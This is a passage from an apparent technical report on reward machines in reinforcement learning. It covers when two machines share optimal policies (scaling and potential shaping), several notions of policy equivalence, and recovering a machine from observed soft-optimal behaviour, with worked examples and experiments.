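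This works well for comparing reward functions on a fixed set of states, but it is less useful for merging nodes because it depends on which arrows enter a node. For example, suppose M₄, the clumsy version of the coffee automaton, has M's rewards. Its duplicate nodes u1a and u1b have the same future but different incoming arrows, so the zero-divergence condition gives them different rewards, and Moore's algorithm would then not merge them.

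### Why no other change is safe everywhere

If two machines have the same set of optimal policies in every environment, then one must come from the other by scaling and shaping. This report also derives this result itself, although the two steps closely resemble published results. The derivation assumes that the machines read the same labels and share a discount factor with 0 < γ < 1. "Every environment" includes all finite environments with two or more actions and any transition probabilities. We put labels on transitions, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do, so that transitions out of the same state can have different labels. Labelling states instead would also work, since we could make a copy of each state for each label that leads into it.

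The first step shows that one machine's return is an affine function of the other's. Let G₁(w) and G₂(w) be the returns of the two machines on the infinite sequence w. If G₁ is the same for all sequences, every policy is optimal under machine 1 in every environment. The same must hold for machine 2, so G₂ is also constant and the two returns differ by a constant.

Otherwise, pick sequences h and l with G₁(h) > G₁(l), and take any w whose return lies between them:

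G₁(w) = pG₁(h) + (1 − p)G₁(l) for some p between 0 and 1.

Now build an environment with a single real decision. Action A produces the labels w for certain. Action B produces h with probability p and l with probability 1 − p. After that, all actions have the same effect. Under machine 1 the two actions tie, so both are optimal. They must both be optimal under machine 2, which means that

G₂(w) = pG₂(h) + (1 − p)G₂(l).

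Both machines therefore place w at the same fraction of the way from l to h. If w lies outside that range, the same argument works with the three sequences in a different order. So for every w,

G₂(w) = cG₁(w) + k, where c = [G₂(h) − G₂(l)] / [G₁(h) − G₁(l)].

The number c is positive because, in an environment that offers a choice between h and l, only h is optimal under machine 1 and therefore also under machine 2.

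(A finite environment that produces one fixed sequence can only produce one that eventually repeats. But any other sequence agrees with some repeating sequence for as many steps as we like, and discounting makes the rest negligible, so the equation holds for all sequences.)

The second step turns this line into a potential. Run both machines side by side on the same labels, and let (u, v) be a pair of nodes they can reach together. Let x be a history of t labels that leads there, with discounted rewards so far of g₁ and g₂. Substituting the sequence x followed by w into the equation above gives

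cG₁(u, w) − G₂(v, w) = (g₂ − cg₁ − k)/γᵗ.

The right side doesn't depend on w, and the left side doesn't depend on x. Both sides must therefore equal a number that belongs to the pair (u, v) alone. Call it Φ(u, v). If the label a takes the pair to (u′, v′), comparing the returns before and after a gives

reward of machine 2 = c · (reward of machine 1) + γΦ(u′, v′) − Φ(u, v).

This is scaling by c followed by shaping on the paired machine, whose nodes are the pairs.

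The potential may need the pairs because neither machine is guaranteed to contain enough information by itself. For example, when Z is machine 1 and Y is machine 2, the potential depends on whether the last label was c, which Z can't record because it has only one node.

The result also gives a test, which normalises both machines with the same reference label and runs them side by side. The machines have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when there is a single positive constant c such that, at every pair of states the run reaches, the rewards of one machine are c times those of the other. If the test fails, the two machines have different optimal actions in some environment of the kind above, with one decision and two actions.

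### Environments without chance

The proof fails without lotteries. For example, one variant of the office machine N gives a reward of 1 if the agent first reaches the office at an even-numbered step and 0.95 if it does so at an odd-numbered one. In a deterministic environment, the variant and N have the same optimal policies, which are those that reach the office as early as possible. The variant's returns for arriving at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.855, 0.81 and about 0.69, so arriving earlier is still better, as it is under N.

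Suppose the agent must choose between reaching the office at step 1 for certain and reaching it at step 0 with probability 0.88, with no second chance. The certain option is better under N, at 0.9 against 0.88, but the gamble is better under the variant, at 0.88 against 0.855. The two machines give all sequences the same order but differ in how much better one sequence is than another, and this can change the optimal policy when the agent has to take risks.

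Skalse and colleagues find the same gap when people infer a reward function from comparisons between trajectories. Error-free comparisons can reveal less than noisy ones, because they show only which trajectory is better. If the chance of a mistake depends on how close the two returns are, the frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart they are.

Soft-optimal policies carry information about sizes as well. In an environment with one decision between two actions A and B, the probability of A divided by the probability of B is

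exp((expected return of A − expected return of B)/λ).

If two machines have the same soft-optimal policies in every environment at the same λ, they must therefore agree on all differences between returns, so c = 1. At a fixed λ, two machines have the same soft-optimal policies in every environment exactly when they differ by shaping on the paired machine, with no scaling.

### The theorems for ordinary reward functions

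Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves optimal policies and that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to do so. Jenner and colleagues point out that the original proof allows any state to follow any other, whereas a designer usually knows that some transitions are impossible. In a grid world, for instance, the agent can't jump across the map, wherever the walls are. Jenner and colleagues prove that shaping is still the only safe addition under a much weaker condition called *distinguishing actions*. If two different states can follow the current one, the agent must have two different actions that could lead to them. Some condition of this sort is necessary, because if the agent controls nothing, no added reward can change which policies are optimal.

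Scaling doesn't appear in their theorems because, unlike the result about pairs of machines, they require the added reward to preserve the optimal policies whatever the original reward was. Adding twice M's rewards to M itself triples every reward and changes no optimal policy, but adding the same amounts to N changes the best route through the corridor. Under N alone, the agent should go straight to the office. With the added rewards, going straight to the office and then running the errand returns 2.31, while fetching the coffee first returns 2.43. Only shaping can be added to both machines without changing their optimal policies.

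The result for machines most closely resembles a theorem of Skalse and colleagues about preferences between lotteries over trajectories. They show that such preferences determine a reward function up to positive scaling, potential shaping, and arbitrary changes to rewards that the agent can never receive. The potential must be the same at every possible starting state. They rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences between lotteries determine a utility function up to positive scaling and adding a constant, which the first step above proves directly. Their second step, like the one above, shows that the difference between two returns from a given state doesn't depend on the route taken from there.

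Reward machines do not need two of their qualifications. A machine has only one initial node, so its starting potential is the same in every run. Every label sequence occurs in some environment, so no reward on a reachable arrow is free to vary. Both simplifications depend on considering all environments at once. In a single environment, the agent can choose only among the lotteries that its policies produce, so we can infer less about the rewards from its optimal policies.

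## What "the same optimal policy" can mean in one environment

In a single environment, "M and N have the same optimal policy" can mean several things, and some can be true while others are false. Suppose seven cells form a ring, and at each step the agent moves to one of the two neighbouring cells. The agent starts in the hall. It can reach the office in three steps through the coffee room and a passage, or in four steps the other way, through three empty cells. The coffee room is labelled c, the office o, and every other cell n.

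Under both machines, an optimal agent goes to the office by way of the coffee room. It has to under M, while under N it does so only because that route is shorter, with a return of 0.9² = 0.81 compared with 0.9³ = 0.729 for the direct route. After the first visit to the office, neither machine gives any more reward, so every action is optimal. Someone who watches an optimal agent from the start can't tell which machine it has.

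If the agent is in the first empty cell of the direct route, without coffee, then under N it should go on, because the office is three steps ahead (0.81) and four steps back the other way (0.729). Under M it should turn back and fetch the coffee, which returns 0.729, because walking on through the office to the coffee room and back would return only 0.53. So although M and N produce the same behaviour from the start, no single policy is optimal for both everywhere.

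### Four relations and their order

We can separate the possible meanings by running the environment together with both machines, as in the test for attainable equivalence. At each triple (s, u, v) that the agent can reach, we list the actions that are optimal under the first machine and those that are optimal under the second. The machines have

- the same behaviour from the start, if the lists agree at every triple the agent can reach by taking only optimal actions;
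- a shared optimal policy, if the lists have at least one action in common at every reachable triple;
- the same optimal actions, if the lists agree at every reachable triple.

A shared optimal policy must choose well after every attainable history, including histories that only a mistake could produce.

The fourth relation uses soft-optimal policies and comes from Shehab and colleagues, in their 2025 paper. An outside observer sees the agent's current state s and the labels σ so far, but not the machine's node. They therefore describe the agent's behaviour by the *prefix tree policy*

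π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δᵤ*(u0, σ)),

which gives the action probabilities for every attainable label sequence σ and every state s it can lead to. Two machines are *policy-equivalent* in a labelled environment if their soft-optimal policies give the same prefix tree policy. In terms of triples, the soft-optimal probabilities must agree at every triple the agent can reach.

Policy-equivalent machines have the same optimal actions. Machines with the same optimal actions have both the same behaviour from the start and a shared optimal policy. None of these implications can be reversed, and neither the same behaviour from the start nor a shared optimal policy implies the other.

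We can show this with M and N alone by varying the building. In the one-way versions below, doors close behind the agent. After it leaves the hall, it can only go forward, whatever it does, and once it reaches the office, it stays there.

| Building | Same behaviour from the start | Shared optimal policy | Same optimal actions | Policy-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, direct route of 4 steps | yes | no | no | no |
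| One-way, direct route of 4 steps | yes | yes | yes | no |
| One-way, direct route of 3 steps | no | yes | no | no |
| One-way, direct route of 2 steps | no | no | no | no |
| One-way, coffee machines on both routes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With one-way doors and a direct route of four steps, the agent's only real choice is in the hall, where the coffee route is better under both machines. A soft-optimal agent still behaves differently under each. With λ = 0.1, it takes the coffee route with probability 0.69 under N, where the two routes differ in value by 0.081. Under M the probability is 0.9997, because the direct route earns nothing and the difference is 0.81.

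If the direct route takes three steps, both routes are worth 0.81 under N. Going by the coffee room is then optimal under both machines, but under N going directly is optimal too. If the direct route takes two steps, it is worth 0.9 under N and the coffee route is worth 0.81, so an optimal agent under N skips the coffee, as it does in the ring.

Sharing an optimal policy is a weak requirement. The machine Z, which always gives a reward of 0, shares an optimal policy with M and one with N in every building. But M and N share none in the ring, so the relation isn't transitive and, unlike the other three relations, doesn't sort machines into classes.

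### Why policy equivalence implies the same optimal actions

Let x stand for a triple, x′ for the next one, and r̄(x, a) for the expected reward of action a. With V for the soft-optimal value, the soft-optimal policy satisfies

λ log π(a | x) = r̄(x, a) + γE[V(x′)] − V(x).

If two machines give the same π, we can subtract one equation from the other. Writing D = V₁ − V₂, we get

r̄₁(x, a) − r̄₂(x, a) = D(x) − γE[D(x′)].

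This is potential shaping with the potential −D, averaged over the possible next states, so the machines have the same optimal actions. For the same reason, machines that are policy-equivalent at one λ are policy-equivalent at every λ.

Cao and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for ordinary reward functions and count the unknowns that remain. With n states and k actions, there are nk expected rewards. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state must add up to 1, so one number per state remains free.

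The set of optimal actions leaves much more freedom in choosing the rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe all the reward functions that fit it. We can pick any value Ψ(x) for each state x, then choose rewards so that every optimal action achieves exactly Ψ(x) and every other action falls short by whatever positive amount we like.

### Ties, mistakes and starting states

A tiny change in the environment can change which actions are optimal. When the direct route takes three steps, both routes are optimal under N. If the coffee route has even a one-in-a-million chance of taking an extra step, only the direct route is optimal under N, and M and N no longer share an optimal policy, although the soft-optimal probabilities would barely change.

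Taking the soft-optimal policy for a very small λ doesn't avoid the problem of ties, because that policy doesn't treat tied actions equally. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a three-state example with γ = 0.9 in which the policy approaches something other than an even mixture of the optimal actions as λ shrinks. This happens because the entropy bonus also counts later choices. Suppose two actions, A and B, tie in reward. After A, two actions are optimal at the next step, while after B only one is, and from then on everything is the same. As λ goes to 0, the odds of A against B approach 2^0.9 to 1, so the agent chooses A about 65% of the time.

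In the ring, M and N have the same behaviour from the start only because an optimal agent never enters the direct route before it has been to the office. If the agent can slip, so that each move has a small chance of taking it the wrong way, it will sometimes end up there without coffee, and it will then turn back under M and go on under N. Starting the agent there would have the same effect. In general, adding a possible starting state can break any of the four relations but can't create one, because it only adds triples at which the machines have to agree.

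A soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability, so from the start it eventually produces every attainable history. Skalse and colleagues prove that the trajectories of such an agent determine its policy in every reachable state, whereas those of an optimal agent give no direct information about the states it avoids.

### Labels and discount factors

Relabelling a cell can change the relation between M and N even if the layout stays the same. If the sensor in the coffee room fails and the room is labelled n, M never gives a reward, so every action is optimal under it. M and N then share an optimal policy but agree in no other sense. Adding a second coffee machine on the direct route makes them agree in all four senses, because every route to the office then passes a coffee machine. Shehab and colleagues therefore define policy equivalence for a reward machine together with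 its labelling in their 2026 paper, where the labels are also unknown. They compare what agents do after the same sequence of states.

The discount factor doesn't affect N's choice as long as the lengths of the routes are certain, because a shorter route is better at any γ between 0 and 1. It matters once the agent has to weigh speed against risk. Take the one-way building with a direct route of two steps, and suppose the office door on that route is stuck for good with probability 0.05. N's options are then as follows:

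| Discount factor | Coffee route | Direct route | Choice under N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.95 · 0.9 = 0.855 | direct |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.95 · 0.99 = 0.9405 | coffee |

Under M, the optimal choice is always to go for coffee. M and N therefore have the same optimal actions at γ = 0.99 but different ones at γ = 0.9, with the switch at γ = 0.95. The switching point depends on how often the door is stuck. If it is stuck only once in 200 times, M and N still have different optimal actions at γ = 0.99 and have the same ones only above γ = 0.995.

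Only finitely many such switches can occur. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, and the returns of any two are either always equal or cross at finitely many discount factors. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the resulting theorem that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. A policy that remains optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1 is called *Blackwell optimal*.

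The result of comparing two machines stops changing once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, but a test at one high γ may not reveal that final result. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) constructs an environment in which one policy is optimal at a high γ without being Blackwell optimal, even though another policy is optimal at that γ and at every higher γ below 1.

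### Agreement in one environment says little about the next

Two machines can be policy-equivalent in one environment but make opposite actions optimal after a small change. Suppose that at each step an agent either does a job, which produces the label "wage", or tosses a coin, which produces "win" or "loss". Machines A and B each have one node. Machine A gives a reward of 1 for a wage and 0 for a win or a loss. Machine B gives 1 for a wage, 100 for a win and −100 for a loss.

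With a fair coin, the average reward for the toss is 0 under both machines. The machines are policy-equivalent, although they emit different rewards on attainable sequences. If the coin comes up "win" 51% of the time, the average reward for the toss rises to 2 under B but stays at 0 under A. An optimal agent then takes the toss under B and works under A.

The proof above only required rewards averaged over next states to match, and those averages depend on the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for reward functions that can depend on the next state. Such a function can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly in one environment and still, in another, have any expected rewards at all for the actions whose transition probabilities differ. A reward machine has less freedom because its rewards depend only on the node and the label, but the coin example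 shows that a match in one environment can still fail in another.

### What a second environment adds

Watching the same agent in two environments can remove the ambiguity. If we know λ, the odds of tossing against working tell us how much better or worse the toss is than the wage. Let J, W and L be the unknown rewards for a wage, a win and a loss. If the agent actually has machine A, the two coins give

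0.5W + 0.5L = J − 1 and 0.51W + 0.49L = J − 1.

Subtracting gives 0.01(W − L) = 0, so W = L = J − 1. We now know the rewards up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Under machine B, the right side of the second equation would be J + 1, so W − L would be 200.

Cao and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for rewards that depend on the state and action. Observing soft-optimal behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or often under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that one can then compute optimal policies for any other environment with the same reward.

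Two environments can be "sufficiently different" for the exact theorem but still so similar that small estimation errors matter. With coins at 50% and 51%, the last step divides by 0.01, so an error in the estimated odds grows a hundredfold. With a 90% coin as the second environment, it grows only two and a half times. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a worse case. An agent with γ = 0.9 earns 1 whenever it is in the second of two states. In one environment its actions have no effect, and in another a single action in a single state has a slight effect. The exact theorem applies to this pair, yet the *negative* of the true reward explains the behaviour almost perfectly in both. In a third environment, where actions do control the state, an agent trained on the negated reward falls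 about 4.81 short of the best value, where no run can earn more than 10 in discounted reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring the angle between the sets of shaping changes that two environments leave open, instead of only checking whether the sets overlap.

The choice of environment can matter as much as the number of environments observed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal, which is close to studying which rewards share an optimal policy. It compares two grids that have the same two kinds of cell but different layouts. Every reward that fits the optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits in the second, but some rewards that fit in the second fail in the first. No number of demonstrations in the second grid can rule those rewards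 out.

Their algorithm picks a few environments that together expose all the available constraints. With optimal demonstrations in small grid worlds, it used about four environments on average, and the learned reward led to optimal behaviour in ten new layouts. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments one at a time. Their method first cycles through them all to get a rough estimate, then collects demonstrations wherever the remaining uncertainty matters most. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

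### Is policy equivalence too fine?

Policy equivalence depends on how much worse the second-best action is, which does not matter to an agent that never takes that action. In the one-way building with a direct route of four steps, M and N would work equally well as instructions for such an agent, but they are not policy-equivalent. M is also not policy-equivalent to a copy that gives a reward of 2 on delivery, although the copy only changes the unit of reward.

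The definition also relies on a particular model of how agents make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or random in exactly the assumed way. The observer also has to know λ to interpret the sizes of the rewards. Villin and colleagues find that their guarantees still hold when λ is wrong, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed λ. The exact form of the bonus is less important, since *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its results from entropy to any strongly convex penalty.

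The differences may also be too small to see. At λ = 0.01, an agent with N takes the longer direct route about once in 3,300 runs, and an agent with M practically never does. At λ = 1, the value Shehab and colleagues use in their 2025 experiments, the agents take the coffee route 52% and 69% of the time, so an observer could tell them apart after a modest number of runs.

The first argument for the definition is that the soft-optimal policy is unique, so it doesn't matter which optimal policy the agent chose, and Z no longer counts as the same as every other machine. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add that entropy can model bounded rationality, in which an agent errs more often when errors lose less reward, so the size of the gap is part of its behaviour.

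The gap also helps predict whether the optimal route will change when the building does. Under N, the coffee route is better by only 0.081, and shortening the direct route by two steps makes the direct route better. Under M, the coffee route is better by 0.81 and stays better however much the direct route is shortened. The two machines have the same list of optimal actions before the change, so the list doesn't show this difference, but the soft-optimal probabilities do (0.69 for N and 0.9997 for M).

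The extra detail is therefore useful evidence for inferring a machine from behaviour. It is unhelpful for checking whether a simpler machine can replace M in one fixed building with an agent that acts optimally, and comparing the optimal actions is a better test there. Some learning algorithms use a stricter test than even policy equivalence. In 2026, Shehab and colleagues presented an algorithm that stops only when all remaining candidates are the same up to renaming. They suggest that it could stop earlier, once the candidates are all policy-equivalent, but leave the test for that to future work.

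## Recovering a machine from the policy it produces

An observer who sees an agent's actions, but not its rewards or its machine's node, can recover the machine only up to policy equivalence. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, gave an algorithm that does this from histories of limited length. The journal version drops "Optimal" from the title and adds experiments with finite data. JIRP's problem was easier because the learner could observe the rewards.

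The observer knows the environment, its labels, the discount factor γ, the entropy weight λ and an upper limit u_max on the number of nodes in the true machine. The observer also knows the prefix tree policy π(a | s, σ), which gives the probability that the agent takes action a at state s after the label sequence σ, for all attainable sequences of up to l labels, where l is called the depth.

### Histories that must end in different nodes

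The agent chooses its actions using only the current state and node. If two label histories lead to the same state but different action probabilities, they must lead to different nodes. Shehab and co-authors call such a pair a *negative example*.

The corridor with M and λ = 0.1 has several. Here the machine also reads the label of the starting cell, so every history begins with n:

| Labels so far | Probability of going left from the hall |
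|---|---|
| n | 0.90 |
| n, o, n | 0.90 |
| n, c, n | 0.06 |
| n, c, n, o, n | 0.50 |

The table contains three different probabilities, so the machine has at least three nodes. The first two histories could share a node, but the table doesn't prove that they do, because two different nodes that lead to the same behaviour also produce equal probabilities.

### Searching for a graph

The algorithm first looks for the machine's nodes and arrows, without rewards. I will call this the *graph*. It uses a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist. For every pair of nodes i and j and every label k, one variable says whether k leads from i to j. Node 1 is the initial node. The conditions are:

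- **Deterministic.** No label leads from one node to two different nodes.
- **Complete.** Every label leads somewhere from every node.
- **Negative examples.** The two histories in each negative example end in different nodes.
- **Non-stuttering (optional).** If a label leads into a node, the same label loops at that node.

The algorithm stores the arrows for each label as a matrix of zeros and ones. Multiplying the matrices for a history's labels in order gives a vector with a single 1, which marks the final node. The third condition requires the vectors for the two histories to have their 1s in different places.

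The non-stuttering condition suits tasks in which it doesn't matter how long the agent stays on a label. M and N satisfy it, but M₄ doesn't, because repeated n's move it back and forth between u1a and u1b. A machine for Xu and colleagues' car, which must stop at some intersections for exactly one time unit, couldn't satisfy it either. When the condition does hold, the observer can shorten each run of a repeated label to a single one, which makes many negative examples redundant.

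The solver starts with one node and adds another each time it proves that no graph of the current size works. In the corridor, it fails with one node and with two. With three, each hall situation in the table (no coffee, coffee in hand, coffee delivered) gets its own node. The agent reads n whenever it enters the hall, so n leads into all three nodes, and by the non-stuttering condition n also loops at all three. Entering the hall never changes the node, so the change from "no coffee" to "coffee in hand" must happen on c, and the change to "delivered" on o. With deep enough histories, the solver finds exactly two graphs, M's graph and the same graph with the names of the two later nodes swapped.

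### Fitting the rewards

The second stage looks for reward values that make the observed policy soft-optimal on this graph. They have to satisfy

λ log π(a | s, u) = E[δᵣ(u, L(s′)) + γV(s′, u′)] − V(s, u)

for every action at every reachable pair (s, u). The left side is known, and the right side is linear in the unknown rewards δᵣ and values V, so this is a system of linear equations.

M's graph in the corridor gives 14 equations, one for each of the two actions at each of the seven reachable pairs. The equations have 16 unknowns (nine rewards and seven values), so the solution can't be unique. M's own rewards are one solution, and the shaped version that gives 0.45 for picking up the coffee is another. The algorithm solves the system with a method from *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024), which describes all rewards that fit a policy and can restrict them to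 a chosen form. Here, rewards can depend only on the node and the label.

### How deep the histories must go

No finite set of histories covers everything an agent might do, and a graph that fits all histories of ten labels might not fit one of eleven. But Shehab and colleagues prove that if a graph with at most u_max nodes satisfies all negative examples with histories of up to |S|·u_max² labels, it also satisfies all those with longer histories.

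Suppose it doesn't. Then two histories x and y, at least one of them longer than the limit, lead to the same state s and the same node v in the learned graph, but have different action probabilities. The true machine must be at different nodes, say u after x and u′ after y.

Suppose we run the environment, the true machine and the learned graph together. The trajectory that produces x ends at the triple (s, u, v), and the one that produces y ends at (s, u′, v). If a trajectory visits the same triple twice, we can cut out everything between the two visits. The shortened trajectory is still possible, because which states can come next depends only on the current state. It also still ends at the same triple, because both machines are deterministic and continue from the same nodes as before.

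We repeat this until no triple occurs twice. There are at most |S|·u_max² triples, so each shortened history has at most that many labels. After both shortened histories, the environment is still in s and the learned graph is still at v. The true machine is still in u after one and u′ after the other, so the action probabilities still differ. The learned graph therefore violates a negative example within the limit, which contradicts the assumption.

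Partition refinement gives a smaller limit, as it did for attainable equivalence. Suppose a graph satisfies all negative examples up to depth |S|·(2u_max − 1). Each reachable pair of a state and a learned node can be reached by a history of at most |S|·u_max labels, so we can read off one set of action probabilities for each pair. This gives two deterministic systems that output action probabilities, one made of pairs (state, true node) and the other of pairs (state, learned node), with at most 2|S|·u_max pairs in total. Moore's algorithm starts with at least one block per state, so if the systems ever disagree, they do so after at most |S|·(2u_max − 1) labels. They agree up to that depth by assumption, so they always agree. For 16 states and four nodes, this lowers the limit from 256 labels to 112.

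### A graph that no rewards fit

The published theorem states that the reward machine returned by the algorithm is policy-equivalent to the true one. The proof above doesn't establish this, because it is only about the graph. It shows that the state and the learned node always determine the agent's action probabilities, but not that there are rewards for the graph's arrows that would produce those probabilities.

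Cao and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the state and action as well as the node, every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward. The simplest such reward is λ log π(a | s, u), which makes every value V zero. A reward machine has fewer free parameters, and the example of a small building shows that they may be too few to make a given policy soft-optimal.

The agent starts in a hall with four one-way doors. Each door leads through two rooms to the same final room, which is labelled n and has no exit. The labels on the four routes are "c, o", "o, c", "c, c" and "o, o". Under M, only the first route gives a reward. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the agent takes that route with probability 0.45 and each of the others with probability 0.18. After the agent goes through a door, all actions have the same effect, so it acts at random.

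The action probabilities in this building depend only on which room the agent is in. There are no negative examples at any depth, so the solver accepts a graph with one node. That node would have a reward r_c for c, a reward r_o for o and a reward for n that doesn't affect the choice. The agent prefers "c, o" to "c, c", so γ(r_o − r_c) must be positive. It is indifferent between "o, o" and "o, c", so γ(r_o − r_c) must also be zero. No rewards can meet both requirements, although the graph satisfies every condition the solver was given.

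Shehab and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that the set of rewards of a restricted form can be empty for a given policy. According to an appendix on one experiment in the journal version of the 2025 paper, a perfect fit is generally not guaranteed.

The gap is easy to repair in principle. If no rewards fit a graph, the algorithm can reject it and use the solver to find another, adding a node when it has rejected all the graphs of the current size. The true graph passes both tests, so the search ends with at most as many nodes as the true machine has. The result is then policy-equivalent to the true machine by the depth theorem, and no policy-equivalent machine is smaller. In the building with four doors, the search ends at two nodes, and one solution is the machine K, which gives 1 for an o directly after a c. However, the algorithm may have to go through many graphs before it finds one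 that works.

### Four tasks with the exact policy

Shehab and colleagues first tested the method with the true action probabilities, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. "Limit" is the theorem's |S|·u_max², with u_max equal to the true number of nodes:

| Task | States | True nodes | Limit | Depth used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | true graph |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | true graph |
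| Block stacking | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | true graph |
| Stack-avoid | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | a graph with three nodes |

In the patrol task, an agent that sometimes slips visits four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. The solver found six graphs, which are all the same machine with the three nodes other than the initial one named in the 3! = 6 possible ways. The non-stuttering condition cut the negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from about 7 seconds to 0.8. It saved far more time in writing out the conditions for the solver.

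In the second task, a hallway labelled H separates the rooms. The shortest sequence that takes the machine to its last node is A, H, B, H, C instead of A, B, C, so the observer needs longer histories. The number of states fell from 16 to 9, which lowers the theorem's limit, but the depth used rose from 6 to 9. The distance between important labels can therefore matter more than the number of states.

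In the block-stacking task, a robot must arrange three blocks on three piles to produce three particular configurations in order. All other configurations share one label. The solver found two graphs, which again differed only in names.

The depths used are far below the limits because the limits cover the worst possible environment and machine. An observer can also stop early without knowing how close the environment is to the worst case. The solver's solutions are the graphs that satisfy all the negative examples, and they always include the true graph if the solver may use enough nodes. If all the solutions are the same up to renaming, the observer has found the true graph, whatever the depth.

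### Stack-avoid: success and failure in one node

The fourth task adds a configuration d that the robot must avoid while producing a and then b. If the robot succeeds, the machine moves to a node u2 that gives a reward of 1 forever. If the robot passes through d, it gets 0.2 once and the machine moves to u3, which gives 0 forever.

Nothing the robot does after that affects its rewards, so it acts completely at random in both u2 and u3. Histories such as "a, I, b" and "a, I, d, b", where I stands for all other configurations, lead to the same behaviour. No negative example separates success from failure, and the solver finds a graph with three nodes in which the two outcomes lead to the same node.

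This merger is correct for predicting what the robot does. The nodes u2 and u3 are shift-equivalent, like the earlier pair in which one node always gives 1 and the other always gives 0. We can therefore merge them by moving the difference of 10 in their later returns to the arrows that lead into the merged node. If the first 1 arrives on the step that completes the task, the smaller machine can give 10 on that step and nothing afterwards. Passing through d still earns 0.2. Every sequence has the same return as before, so the two machines have the same soft-optimal policy in this environment and in every other.

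The rewards on the smaller machine's arrows still show that the robot prefers reaching b to reaching d. But, as in the errand with decorations, the current node no longer shows whether the run has succeeded or failed. A safety monitor that raises an alarm whenever the machine enters the failure node would not work, because the smaller machine has no such node. The smaller machine also doesn't show that the original kept rewarding success for ever, because a single reward of 10 produces the same behaviour.

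Allowing four nodes doesn't bring the distinction back. The solver then found more than 1,000 graphs, because the robot's behaviour doesn't constrain how the machine moves between two nodes where the robot acts at random. Under the non-stuttering condition, each of the labels a, b, d and I can keep the machine in whichever of the two nodes it is in, always send it to the first, or always send it to the second. That gives 3⁴ = 81 possibilities, before counting different arrows into the two nodes and different names. The true machine is among the 1,000, but the data don't distinguish it from the others.

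### Learning from demonstrations

A real observer has a finite number of recorded runs and must estimate the action probabilities by counting. In the journal version, Shehab and colleagues use confidence bounds to accept a pair of histories as a negative example only if the estimated probabilities differ by more than chance is likely to explain. Some pairs will still be accepted by accident, and a single wrong one can rule out the true graph, so they use MAX-SAT to look for a graph that satisfies as many of the negative examples as possible.

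They simulated block stacking with runs of 20 steps:

| Number of runs | Negative examples | Graphs found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 |

After 5,000 runs, two machines remain, each with two namings. One is the true machine. The other differs by a single transition, which takes the machine back a stage if the first configuration reappears late in the task. Ruling out this second machine took more than 100,000 runs.

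In a version of stack-avoid, 1,000 runs left two candidate machines, and a million runs still left both. The wrong machine ignores the forbidden configuration once the robot has completed the first stage. To rule it out, the observer would need runs in which the robot passes through the forbidden configuration and then returns to the first configuration. The robot acts at random after failing, so it seldom gets back there within 20 steps. The theorem concerns which histories are possible, including these, but not how many runs it takes to see enough of them.

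The largest environment was a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to reach three poses in order. Shehab and co-authors divided its joint angles and velocities into bins, which gave about 17.4 million states. For a machine with three nodes, the theorem's limit would be about 157 million steps, but the episodes lasted 160 steps. They trained the arm with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, so its policy was not guaranteed to be soft-optimal. The recovery method still found two machines that were the same up to renaming. The negative examples had false-positive rates of 1.36% to 1.90%, which the method could tolerate because MAX-SAT can leave some of the examples unsatisfied.

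### Mice in a maze

The last experiment used recordings of mice in a labyrinth, published by Rosenberg and colleagues in 2021. Nobody knows what reward machine, if any, a mouse has, so the only test of the learned machine is how well it reproduces the mice's behaviour.

The fitted machine didn't reproduce the mice's behavior very well. The mice never visited most of the states, and about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero. A soft-optimal policy has no zeros, and fitting the rewards requires the logarithm of each probability, so Shehab and colleagues raised all the small values to 0.05. The fitted machine's policy was at a distance of 2.66 from that of the mice, only about a tenth less than the 2.97 for acting completely at random.

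With up to three nodes, one of the recovered machines had a slightly larger distance, 2.71. An extra node can't make the best possible fit worse, since one could leave it unreachable. The result got worse because the solver chooses the graph by its negative examples, before fitting rewards to it. This is the four doors problem in real data, and choosing graphs partly by how well rewards fit them might help. The mice also may not behave like soft-optimal agents with a small reward machine.

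### When the labels are unknown too

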